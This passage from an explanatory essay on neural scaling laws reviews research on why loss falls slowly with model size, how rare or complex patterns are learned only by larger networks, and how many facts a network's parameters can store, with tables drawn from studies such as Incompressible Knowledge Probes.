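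The theory has also failed on the very simple task of learning y = x², which has one input. It predicts that the loss will fall with an exponent of 4, but Liu and Tegmark found an exponent of 1 in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, so the network improved more slowly than the supposed bound allows. The link between dimension and exponent was also less clear when Bahri and colleagues moved from teacher networks to standard image datasets.

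They also merged the classes of an image dataset into broader categories, which made the task coarser but left the exponent unchanged. Changing the images, or adding noise to them, had a strong effect on it. At least for these image classifiers, then, performance on the coarse task didn't improve at a faster rate, which is some evidence against the idea that networks scale well on the broad shape of a problem and badly on its specifics.

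### A wall, or a steep slope

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, judge language models by the standards of scientific simulation. In a typical one-dimensional grid simulation, halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many grid points. Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling, need four times as many samples, and specialists regard that as slow. For language models, Coveney and Succi cite scaling exponents of 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute. Even with a generous exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources, and with 0.05 it takes about a million times. They conclude that scaling can't make these models reliable enough for scientific work without an unreasonable amount of resources.

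Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains why the standard graphs make the trend look better than this. The loss appears to fall steadily as compute grows, but both axes are logarithmic, and the graphs are cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner. Any power law would look the same on such a graph, however small its exponent.

One objection is that these exponents come from formulas in which the loss falls towards zero. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues instead includes a floor for the entropy of text, and its exponents are about a third. With the re-estimated constants, halving the part of the loss due to finite model size takes about 7.3 times the parameters, and halving the part due to finite training data takes about 6.7 times the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so halving the total loss above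 the floor takes about 49 times the compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 400,000 times.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that the loss floor doesn't help, because once it makes up more than a small share of the total loss, the total falls slowly whatever the exponent of the reducible part. The arithmetic is right, but total loss is the wrong measure of missing detail. Most of it is the entropy of the text, which a model doesn't need to remove to get a coefficient right. The reducible loss is a better measure, and halving it takes a large increase in size, but far less than a factor of a million.

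Their point about roughness is stronger. The cell argument assumes a smooth function, but in a turbulent fluid the difference in velocity between two nearby points shrinks only as the cube root of the distance between them. By their formula, this roughness divides the exponent relating loss to parameter count by three. At 20 dimensions, halving the loss would then take about 33,000 times as many parameters, compared with 32 times as many for a smooth function. Fine-grained problems are often rough in this sense, since a small change in the input can change the answer completely.

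### Why structure can make detail cheap

The argument so far assumes that a network learns each region of a problem from examples in that region. For a generic function, the data needed would then grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. But Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, point out that real networks succeed with far less data than this. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has an estimated dimension of about 50. Learning a generic function of that dimension would take over 10<sup>20</sup> examples, and ImageNet has about 10<sup>7</sup>. The tasks that networks learn must therefore have some structure that makes them easier.

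The random hierarchy model is a family of artificial tasks designed to study one kind of structure. Each example starts from a class label, which expands into a short string of high-level features. This string is chosen from several interchangeable ones, much as the same idea can be put in different words. Each feature then expands in the same way into a string of lower-level features, and the process repeats for several levels. The expansion rules are random but fixed for the whole dataset. The network has to recover the label from the bottom row of symbols alone.

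Suppose there are eight labels, three levels of rules, two features in each string and eight interchangeable strings for every label or feature. An example then has eight visible symbols. With eight possible symbols in each position, this makes about 16.8 million different inputs. The team's formula for the number of examples that a deep network needs is

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

where n<sub>c</sub> is the number of labels, m the number of interchangeable strings and L the number of levels. In this case it gives 8 × 8³, or 4,096. A fourth level doubles the length of the input and raises the number of possible inputs to about 280 trillion, but the deep network needs only eight times as many examples, about 33,000. A network with a single hidden layer did far worse in their experiments. It learned the task only from a substantial fraction of all possible inputs.

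The deep networks did this by learning which pairs of symbols are synonyms, meaning that they stand for the same feature. Synonymous pairs have the same statistical relation to the labels. Once there are enough examples to detect that relation, the network can give both pairs the same internal representation. This leaves a problem half as long, and the network can repeat the process one level up. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how the networks' inner layers responded when synonyms were swapped, and found that the layers stopped responding to the swap at about the amount of data where the test error dropped.

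This is a strong reply to any argument that high dimension alone makes a task require impractical resources. The task isn't smooth, since changing one visible symbol can change the label, and the label depends on every symbol in the input. Under the cell picture, this kind of detail should require the most resources, but deep networks learn the task with few.

The reply holds only under two conditions. First, the networks had to learn new internal features. Deep networks trained in a "lazy" regime, where the features barely change, again suffered from the curse of dimensionality. Second, the rules had to leave a detectable correlation between small parts of the input and the label, as randomly chosen rules do. A problem can be perfectly hierarchical without such correlations.

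The error also stayed high until the network had nearly the required number of examples, then fell sharply. Someone who stopped at a tenth of that number might reasonably have concluded that the network would never learn the task.

### An exponent from the statistics of language

A later paper, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea of detectable correlations to real text. It uses two measurements of the text to predict how fast loss falls with more data.

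The first measurement is how the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart. At a separation of n tokens, its strength is roughly n<sup>−β</sup>. A training set of P tokens gives only a noisy estimate of it, with noise of about P<sup>−1/2</sup>. The model can use a correlation once it stands out from the noise, so its horizon n*, the furthest distance from which it can draw useful clues, is where the two are equal:

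$$(n^*)^{-\beta} \approx P^{-1/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n^* \approx P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The second measurement is how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context gets longer. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its final value by about n<sup>−γ</sup>. Putting the horizon in place of n gives the reducible loss:

$$L - H_\infty \approx (n^*)^{-\gamma} \approx P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

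where H<sub>∞</sub> is the uncertainty left with unlimited context. The derivation assumes that a model quickly makes good use of everything within its horizon, so that the horizon is what holds it back.

The team measured both quantities on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and on a set of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
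| Decay of correlations, β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Decay of uncertainty, γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Data needed to halve the reducible loss | about 42 times | about 140 times |

They then trained models from scratch on different amounts of each text. The loss fell at about the predicted rate on both, within the margins of error over most of the range. The loss curves for different context lengths also lined up on a single curve after rescaling with the two measured exponents, which is a more demanding test. The agreement is impressive because nothing in the formula was adjusted to fit the loss curves, but it covers a limited range. The largest training sets gave a horizon of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The predicted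 exponents are also well below the 0.37 that the re-estimated scaling law gives for data, though that figure comes from different text, much larger training runs and a formula with a fitted loss floor.

If the theory does extend that far, a model needs about 58 times the data to draw on clues ten times further back in text like TinyStories. Learning to use a condition that matters fifty pages later would therefore take far more data than learning to use a name that matters a sentence later, however simple the condition may be to apply once found. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures may share the same exponent, because it depends on the text. However, they report that in a simple artificial language, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, learned from less data than transformers did. So a different architecture might slow the growth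 in data needed where a larger model would not.

### Errors that stay put

The formulas above describe averages, which can fall smoothly even when a model never improves on some questions. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) looked for such questions in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested 26 InternVL and QwenVL models, whose language parts have 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images. They also varied image size from 224 pixels to 8K, which changes how many visual tokens the model receives.

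For each pair of a question and one of five model series, they averaged accuracy over all model and image sizes. The average was above 90% in 20.0% of pairs, between 20% and 90% in 49.4%, and below 20% in the remaining 30.7%, which they call "ceiling bound". From the smallest to the largest compute budget, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 0.24 in the middle group but only 0.014 in the ceiling-bound group. This small average rise combines gains and losses, since 32% of the ceiling-bound pairs improved noticeably and 28% got noticeably worse.

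The paper describes about a third of the questions as staying wrong at every size, which is a little stronger than its definition, an average accuracy below 20% across sizes. In a series of six models, a question that only the largest one answered correctly would average 17% and count as ceiling bound. The small average gain suggests that such cases are uncommon, but they are the ones a defender of scaling would most want to see. An average below 20% is also worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On many of these questions, the models must have favored a particular wrong answer, or the answer key may be wrong.

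The skill a question required mattered more than the type of picture. Zhao and colleagues fitted a scaling formula with an error floor to each combination of the two. The floor was usually close to zero for reading text and identifying objects, but it was 78% for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite images. These floors are extrapolated from the models tested, so they don't prove that no larger model would do better. Still, another tenfold increase in size seems unlikely to fix the errors on aerial images.

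Size has similarly uneven effects on questions about three-dimensional objects. One set of thirteen tasks mostly uses objects built from 10 to 15 connected blocks and pictured from two opposite sides. When Qwen3.5 models answered without written reasoning, the 27-billion-parameter model was 18 to 42 percentage points more accurate than the 0.8-billion-parameter model on six of the tasks, including counting the colours in an object and deciding whether it would fit in a container. On the other seven, their accuracy differed by at most 6.4 points. The hardest task for models was giving the exact number of blocks of each colour. People got this right 93.3% of the time, while the best of 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got it right 7.2% of the time.

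Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, on only 800 examples raised the 27-billion-parameter model from 3.0% to 68.6% on the task, so the size of the network had not been the obstacle. The original model had seemed to fail in the way sceptics describe, getting the object roughly right and the specifics wrong. But a small separate network could read the exact counts from the image data entering the model's language part in 65% of cases, so most of the necessary detail was already there, and the model had not learned to use it. Low scores that persist as models grow are evidence against scale alone, but they are little evidence of what neural networks of that size can do.

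### From loss to task scores

A final difficulty is that people who use a model don't care about its loss. Coveney and Succi call the loss a "pseudo-metric" because a lower value doesn't guarantee the better predictions a scientist would want. This weakens their own calculation, since even if halving the loss takes a thousand times the resources, halving the mistakes may not. It equally weakens the optimistic argument that a model must get better at capturing every kind of detail as its loss falls.

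In the fence exercise, one coefficient determined the answer but barely affected the loss. The loss is even less closely related to the score if a model always writes its most probable token. If one wrong coefficient takes the remaining probability, raising the right coefficient's probability from 0.40 to 0.55 moves the score from zero to 100%. Raising it further to 0.95 would lower the loss by more without changing the score.

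Early evidence suggested that loss might still be a good guide. In 2024, Du and colleagues reported that language models of different sizes did about equally well on a range of tasks once their training loss was the same. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, after which their scores began to rise. If that pattern held generally, one could find a task's threshold and use the scaling law to calculate the model size needed to reach it. But nobody can find the threshold from the scores of models that haven't reached it, because those scores are all at the level of guessing.

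The pattern is also less regular than those results implied. In a 2025 meta-analysis of earlier scaling experiments, Lourie and colleagues found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. In the rest, it jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no clear trend or got worse as the loss improved. A forecast of the average loss is therefore not enough to predict whether a particular kind of error will go away. Predicting that requires measuring the error itself at several model sizes, and even then the trend is often too irregular to extend.

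## Why larger models learn rarer and more complex patterns

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even if its individual abilities appear suddenly, because averaging over thousands of small jumps smooths them out. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this observation into a theory of what larger models gain. They suppose that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, such as carrying out addition or retrieving a fact. In their theory, a network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.

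### Skills in order of use

The theory makes two further assumptions. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the use of quanta follows a power law. The kth quantum in order of use helps with a share of predictions proportional to k<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, for some positive α. If every quantum saves the same amount of loss whenever it applies, a network that has learned the first n quanta has a reducible loss proportional to

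$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If each quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's parameter count. The loss due to finite size then falls as a power of that count, as in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues.

On this theory, a network can learn much more detail even when its loss falls slowly. Suppose α is one third, close to the published exponent for parameters. A network ten times larger learns ten times as many quanta, but its reducible loss falls by only a little over half. The last quanta it learns come up about 22 times less often than the last ones the smaller network learned, so learning each one reduces the loss very little.

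To check that networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 subtasks that meets the assumptions. Each input is a string of 100 bits with a marker for the subtask, and the network must decide whether the three bits assigned to that subtask contain an odd or even number of ones. The most common subtask comes up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. For each subtask, networks above a rough threshold size learned it and smaller ones failed. Averaged over all the subtasks, the loss fell as a power law in network size.

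Real text fits the theory less neatly. The same team measured the loss of the Pythia language models, which have between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, on each of about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. The theory can account for this if most predictions depend on several quanta. However, this assumption makes the theory harder to refute, because enough quanta per token could reproduce almost any smooth curve.

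The theory also predicts how loss should fall with more data. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the data exponent should be α/(α+1), where α is the parameter exponent. The original parameter exponent, 0.339, implies a data exponent of 0.253, and the original fit gave 0.285. The constants re-estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues agree less well, giving a predicted data exponent of 0.258 and a fitted one of 0.366. The evidence that networks learn common patterns before rare ones is stronger than the evidence that they learn in equal, indivisible units.

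### Which features a small network keeps

The quantization model assumes an order of learning. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) derives one for a network simple enough to analyse exactly.

Their network learns a mixture of regression tasks. In each task, it predicts a list of numbers, and each number depends on the input along a single direction, which counts as one feature of the task. A feature's variance is the average squared error the network makes by ignoring it. The network must first compress the input into a smaller set of numbers that all the tasks use. The size of this set is the network's width. No two tasks share a feature, so learning one task never helps with another.

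Ignoring a feature costs its variance, but only when its task comes up. The average cost, which Huang and colleagues call the feature's utility, is therefore

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

where π<sub>k</sub> is the frequency of task k and λ<sub>k,j</sub> is the variance of its jth feature. They prove that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utilities, one for each unit of width.

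Suppose a common task makes up 92% of the data and a rare one 8%, and that each task's features have variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

| Width | Feature added | Its utility | Share of the rare task's error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.92 | 100% |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.23 | 100% |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.102 | 100% |
| 4 | Rare task, first | 0.08 | 39% |
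| 5 | Common task, fourth | 0.058 | 39% |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.037 | 39% |
| 7 | Common task, sixth | 0.026 | 39% |
| 8 | Rare task, second | 0.02 | 24% |

A network of width 3 removes 76% of the total error, yet on the rare task it does no better than a network that always gives the average answer. This is very close to what sceptics say about large models. Increasing the width to 4, with no other change, removes most of the error on the rare task.

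Complexity delays learning in the same way rarity does. If the rare task had the same total variance spread evenly over 100 features, the utility of each would be about 0.0013. The network would then learn 26 features of the common task before its first feature of the rare one, and would need a width of 126 to learn the rare task completely.

The order in which networks learn features depends on the mixture of data, not on how important the features are, as with gossip and mathematics in a web crawl. Raising the rare task's share from 8% to 24% would move its first feature from fourth place to second, so a network half as wide would learn it.

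Huang and colleagues trained networks of many widths on mixtures of 32 tasks, and the error on each task closely matched the prediction. The order also held when they made the rarest tasks the most complex, but frequency alone no longer predicted it, since a common but complicated task could come after a rarer, simpler one. Training the narrower networks for a million steps instead of the usual 100,000 did not help them with the tasks they had missed.

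All of these networks could represent the missed tasks, but competition from other tasks in the mixture kept the narrow ones from learning them. The theorem probably overstates that competition for language, where skills overlap. For example, a model that has learned to follow an argument about contracts has presumably learned something that helps it follow one about geometry.

### Learning a rare task and forgetting it

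The theorem concerns the best possible network of each width, which training might not produce. Rare tasks are particularly hard to learn because the network has to retain what it learned from one example until the next one arrives.

In the example, a network of width 3 uses all of its width for features of the common task, each with a utility of at least 0.102. A batch of examples from the rare task shifts the parameters partly towards the rare feature, which has a utility of 0.08. The next batches from the common task shift them back because the common feature being lost has a higher utility, so the network repeatedly learns and forgets the rare task. At width 4, the weakest common feature has a utility of only 0.058, so the rare feature can replace it permanently.

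Huang and colleagues calculate how quickly a network with a single unit forgets a rare task. Each update on the common task reduces the unit's alignment with the rare one by a fraction equal to about twice the learning rate (the size of the training step). With a learning rate of 0.01, about 13% of the alignment remains after 100 updates and almost none after 1,000.

A wider network forgets less about a rare task because common tasks change its parameters less. The common tasks produce updates only through the errors the network still makes on them. Once it has learned nearly everything useful about those tasks, their updates become weak and leave what it has learned about the rare task mostly intact.

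To isolate this effect, the team withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied the missing examples in one concentrated batch. The total number of examples was the same for every gap length. In narrow networks, the signal for the rare task rose after each batch and decayed almost to zero before the next. Wide networks kept part of the signal and built on it. Medium-width networks learned the task when the gaps were short and failed when they were long.

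Memorisation can help a network learn rules. A network that sees an example of a rule only once in a thousand steps has to retain something of that example to compare with the next one. Critics often treat a model's memory for individual examples as a substitute for understanding, and sometimes it is.

### Injecting rare tasks into language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in language models. They trained OLMo models, whose design and training code are public, at five nominal sizes (4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters) on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in one of two artificial tasks that a web crawl would almost certainly not contain.

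For both tasks, they picked 100 random tokens and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a third token shows whether the first token's number is smaller than the second's. For example, in the training sequence "address analyze pony", "pony" means that the number for "address" is smaller than the number for "analyze". In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the first two, with 100 subtracted if the sum reaches 100. They trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs in each task and used the other half to test whether a model had learned the rule or only the examples.

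The frequency ranged from about a thousand examples in every batch to one example every ten batches. A batch in the comparison experiments held about 4 million tokens. At the lowest frequency, a full run of 50,000 steps would include about 5,000 examples, enough to show each training pair once on average.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. They also did better on pairs they had never seen, so they were not just memorising more. The addition task was harder, and only the larger models at the higher frequencies suddenly switched from memorising examples to applying the rule.

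The effect of size depended on how rare the task was. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, a small model that reached the same loss on ordinary text as a larger one also had about the same loss on the comparison task. Size made learning faster but did not change what a model could learn. With one example per batch, the smaller models' loss on the task levelled off, one model after another, while the larger models kept improving. The larger models also had lower loss on the task for the same training compute, so the result doesn't depend on training them with more compute.

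The spacing of the examples also mattered. When the team grouped the same number into fewer batches with longer gaps between them, the models learned the task less well, though short gaps made almost no difference.

The team also measured interference directly in the first-layer units that mattered most for the comparison task. They calculated how much the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that would improve the task, with zero meaning no overlap. In the model with 20 million parameters, the overlap averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In the model with 1 billion, it averaged less than 0.0001 and varied much less. Ordinary text therefore repeatedly interfered with learning the rare task in the small model but had little effect on it in the large one.

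These experiments are good evidence that increasing size alone can enable a model to learn a rare rule it would otherwise miss. However, they cover only two short, artificial tasks, and the largest model is small by current standards. They also don't show that size is the only remedy, and Huang and colleagues don't claim that it is. They note that increasing a task's frequency may take fewer resources than enlarging the model, and that other researchers have found ways to keep the updates for one task from undoing those for another.

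### Whether more data can replace size

The width-3 network would never learn its rare task, however much it was trained. The scaling law gives a rough estimate of where a similar limit might lie for language models.

For a fixed compute budget, which limits the product of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), the loss is lowest when moving a little compute from parameters to data, or the other way, would bring no gain. Differentiating the scaling law, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* does, gives the condition

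$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At that point, the penalty for finite training is α/β times the penalty for finite size. The loss of a compute-optimal model above the floor E is therefore

$$L - E = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)$$

A smaller model with N<sub>s</sub> parameters and unlimited data pays only the penalty for finite size, A/N<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>. If even this is larger than the bigger model's total, the smaller model can never catch up. That happens when

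$$\frac{N_s}{N} < \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

The threshold is about a tenth of the larger model's size with Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, and about a seventh with the re-estimated ones. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to runs on a different collection of web text, with both exponents set equal at 0.353, and its constants also give about a seventh.

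Chinchilla is close to compute-optimal under the re-estimated law. The same law gives the amount of text that smaller models would need to match it:

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1 |
| 35 billion | about 3.6 trillion | 1.3 times |
| 17.5 billion | about 29 trillion | 5 times |
| 14 billion | about 140 trillion | 20 times |
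| 10 billion | no amount is enough | – |

Training on more data can make up for a modest cut in model size, but not for a large one. Matching a model's performance with one half its size takes only 30% more training compute, and the smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train small models far past the compute-optimal point for this reason. Below a certain size, though, a model can't match the larger one on any amount of data. That minimum size rises if developers also train the larger model on more data than is compute-optimal. With unlimited data for both, no smaller model would catch up.

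These figures extrapolate a fitted curve far beyond its data. The original runs used at most 500 billion tokens, whereas the threshold assumes an infinite number. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* reports that the formula's average error score was about eleven times higher on larger runs left out of the fit than on the runs used to fit it. The threshold is also sensitive to the exponents. Huang and colleagues make a similar argument, but the exponents they print for this law, 0.46 and 0.51, differ from the fitted ones and would put the threshold at about a quarter. The form of the law implies some limit, but its position is uncertain.

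The limit also applies to average loss on a fixed mixture of text, so a 10-billion-parameter model may still be able to learn a particular detail that Chinchilla learned. In the regression example, extra data of the same kind did not help the narrow network, but a different mixture moved the rare task up the order. A developer who knows which detail matters can often supply more examples of it, and the small model will then learn it at the expense of something else.

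Scaling has an advantage when nobody knows in advance which details will matter, because a larger network learns more of everything in its data. But it is arguably an inefficient way to learn any particular detail. However large the network, some patterns will still be too rare or too complex for it to learn, and a hard problem may depend on them.

### What larger models do better on reasoning questions

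The experiments so far used patterns whose frequency the researchers knew or controlled. In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) instead compared already trained models to find out what the larger ones do differently. They tested two pairs of models, each pair from one family, on questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. The larger models were more accurate, by 6.4 percentage points for Qwen3 (32 versus 8 billion parameters) and 7.4 for GPT-OSS (120 versus 20 billion).

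Each model answered every question ten times. For each pair, Lin and Huang kept the questions that the larger model got right at least six more times than the smaller one, which left 115 for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS. They gave both models' written reasoning to Gemini 3 Pro, which listed the strengths of the larger model's reasoning. They then grouped these descriptions, nearly 2,000 for each pair, by similarity.

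The most common theme was the handling of constraints. The larger models more often worked out the conditions an answer had to satisfy, including unstated ones, and used them to rule out possibilities and check intermediate steps. The smaller models relied more on trial and error. In programming, the larger models were better at updating variables after every operation and at reproducing exact sequences of characters. In the fence exercise, a model with this strength would check that the sides of the rectangle add up to 40 metres, which would reveal the wrong coefficient.

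If this description is right, larger models know more rare facts and are also better at catching the small errors that spoil an otherwise sound solution. That is encouraging for defenders of scaling, but the method could easily exaggerate the pattern. The prompt told Gemini which model was correct and asked it to explain that model's success, which pushed it toward finding strengths in the reasoning. Lin and Huang also left out the questions on which the smaller model did better, where the same procedure might have found strengths in that model's reasoning. A fairer test would hide which answer was correct and include questions on which each model did better.

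The study can't show whether these strengths follow the order of utility either, because Lin and Huang did not measure how often this kind of checking occurs in the training data. Careful checking may be a rare pattern that only larger networks retain, or a common one that takes many features to learn. The models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the gains reflect size combined with a chain of thought.

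## How many specific facts a network can store

A network that has learned to check its constraints still can't work out where a minor official was born. It has to store that fact, and its parameters have limited capacity. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang centred a well-known criticism of language models on this limit in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023).

Chiang argues that a language model is a form of lossy compression of the web, which permanently discards part of the original and fills the gaps with plausible text. He compares it to a photocopier at a German construction company. In 2013, workers there copied a floor plan whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored similar-looking patches of the page once and reused them. A blurred copy would have warned readers of a problem,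 but this one was sharp, so the error was harder to notice. Chiang writes that if a program has discarded 99% of the original, nobody should be surprised when it makes up much of what it gives back.

Chiang saw that compression can also produce something like understanding, and like Gwern he used arithmetic as the example. But he thought GPT-3 had not learned the rules, because it got only about 10% of five-digit sums right. He also said the analogy would no longer hold if models began to produce text as good as the text they learned from. Developers now train models on text generated by other models, which weakens the analogy. It still applies to arbitrary facts, because a model can't pass on a birthplace it never stored.

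The computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied a week later in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). He compared a language model to frozen orange juice, from which the maker removes the water so that the buyer can add different water later. Many possible Wikipedia articles would explain a topic equally well, and the real one is a random pick from among them. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the article x. A program p might instead describe a whole set of m suitable articles that includes x, with

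$$|p| + \log_2 m \approx K(x)$$

An ideal chatbot keeps p and discards the log₂ m bits that pick out one article from the set. It draws a fresh article each time, so it loses nothing that a reader needs.

This answer works for wording but not for the official's birthplace. Every acceptable article names the same town, so the bits that specify the town belong to p. A model that can't store those bits draws from too large a set, which includes articles that name the wrong town. How often that happens depends on how much a network can store.

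### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured capacity by training networks on facts about invented people. Because the facts followed no pattern, the researchers could calculate how many bits it took to specify them all, then use a model's loss to find how many of those bits it had learned. Networks stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random bit strings, which a network can predict only by memorising them, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

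Converting these rates into a number of facts requires knowing how many bits each fact takes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution opened, which takes about 9 bits if it could be any of the last 500 years.

| Bits per parameter | What the network memorised | Capacity of a trillion parameters | Founding years, at 9 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented facts, shown about 100 times | 125 gigabytes | 111 billion |
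| 1.4 | Invented facts, in a mixture-of-experts network, which runs only some of its parameters for each token | 175 gigabytes | 156 billion |
| 2 | Invented facts, shown about 1,000 times | 250 gigabytes | 222 billion |
| 3.6 | Random strings of bits | 450 gigabytes | 400 billion |

These are upper limits, since the same parameters also have to hold grammar and skills. The limits are small compared with the training text. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens come to nearly 70 terabytes at four or five characters each, so a trillion parameters could hold less than 1% of that, close to the ratio Chiang imagined. Even perfect compression would leave about 5 terabytes if each token has 2.6 bits of real unpredictability, the floor in the re-estimated scaling law. But most of that unpredictability is in the wording, which the model doesn't need to store.

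The capacity looks large compared with the number of facts people have recorded in structured form. Li reports that Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a network with a trillion parameters could store every fact in Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, after 100 passes through the data. This would be hard to achieve with ordinary training text, which doesn't repeat an obscure fact 100 times.

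### Facts that few documents contain

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how a model's accuracy on factual questions depends on repetition in its training data. For each question in two standard quiz sets, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The count was rough, because in a sample of 300 of these documents only a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. It still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when the count was about ten and over 55% when it was ten thousand.

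People who could see the background text did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that rare questions are not inherently harder. The team also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the original model had already failed most of them.

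They then estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. BLOOM's accuracy on these questions rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. If that trend continued, matching humans would take more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM. Adding more web text also seemed unlikely to help much, since five separately collected datasets largely agreed on which facts were common.

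The figure was never a safe forecast, because the BLOOM models all learned from the same collection of text and the line extended almost seven orders of magnitude past the largest of them. Li's benchmark uses different questions, so it can't test the figure directly, but it shows how much obscure knowledge later and larger models have learned.

### Sorting facts by obscurity

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, published Incompressible Knowledge Probes in April 2026 and later revised it. The benchmark has 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't derive, and the revised results use the 1,311 that passed a check for ambiguity. About 40% come from Wikidata, and a quarter ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, colleague or institution connected with them. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions.

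Li sorted the questions into seven tiers by putting them to six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to the tier of the first model that answers it correctly, and the last tier holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly. The question of who composed *Giselle* is in tier 2, and the founding year of National Pingtung University of Education is in tier 4. He then tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters.

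| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

The gains are small in tier 1 because nearly all the models get those facts right, and in tier 7 because nearly all of them are too small to do so. In each tier between, accuracy climbs steeply over a range of model sizes. The average score across tiers rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase, and size accounts for 91% of the variation between models.

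This pattern gives good reason to doubt the 10<sup>18</sup> figure. On tier 6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model, scored 46.4% with written reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 69.5%. At 7.7 points per tenfold increase in size, that difference implies that GPT-5.5 is a thousand times larger, with over a quadrillion parameters. Without written reasoning, the gap is wider and the implied factor is about four million. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, but it can't be nearly that large. Either accuracy on tier 6 starts to climb steeply just beyond the largest open models, or OpenAI's training data and methods are better. In both cases, a line fitted to the flat early part of the curve greatly overstates the size needed, and the BLOOM line may have overstated it for the same reason.

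The benchmark makes the effect of size look more consistent than it is. Li discarded about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one didn't. Many of these were probably ambiguous, but some must have been real cases where a larger model knew less. The tiers also don't reflect how many obscure facts exist. Tiers 1 to 6 contain only questions that at least one model could answer, and the best models reach only 22% to 28% on tier 7.

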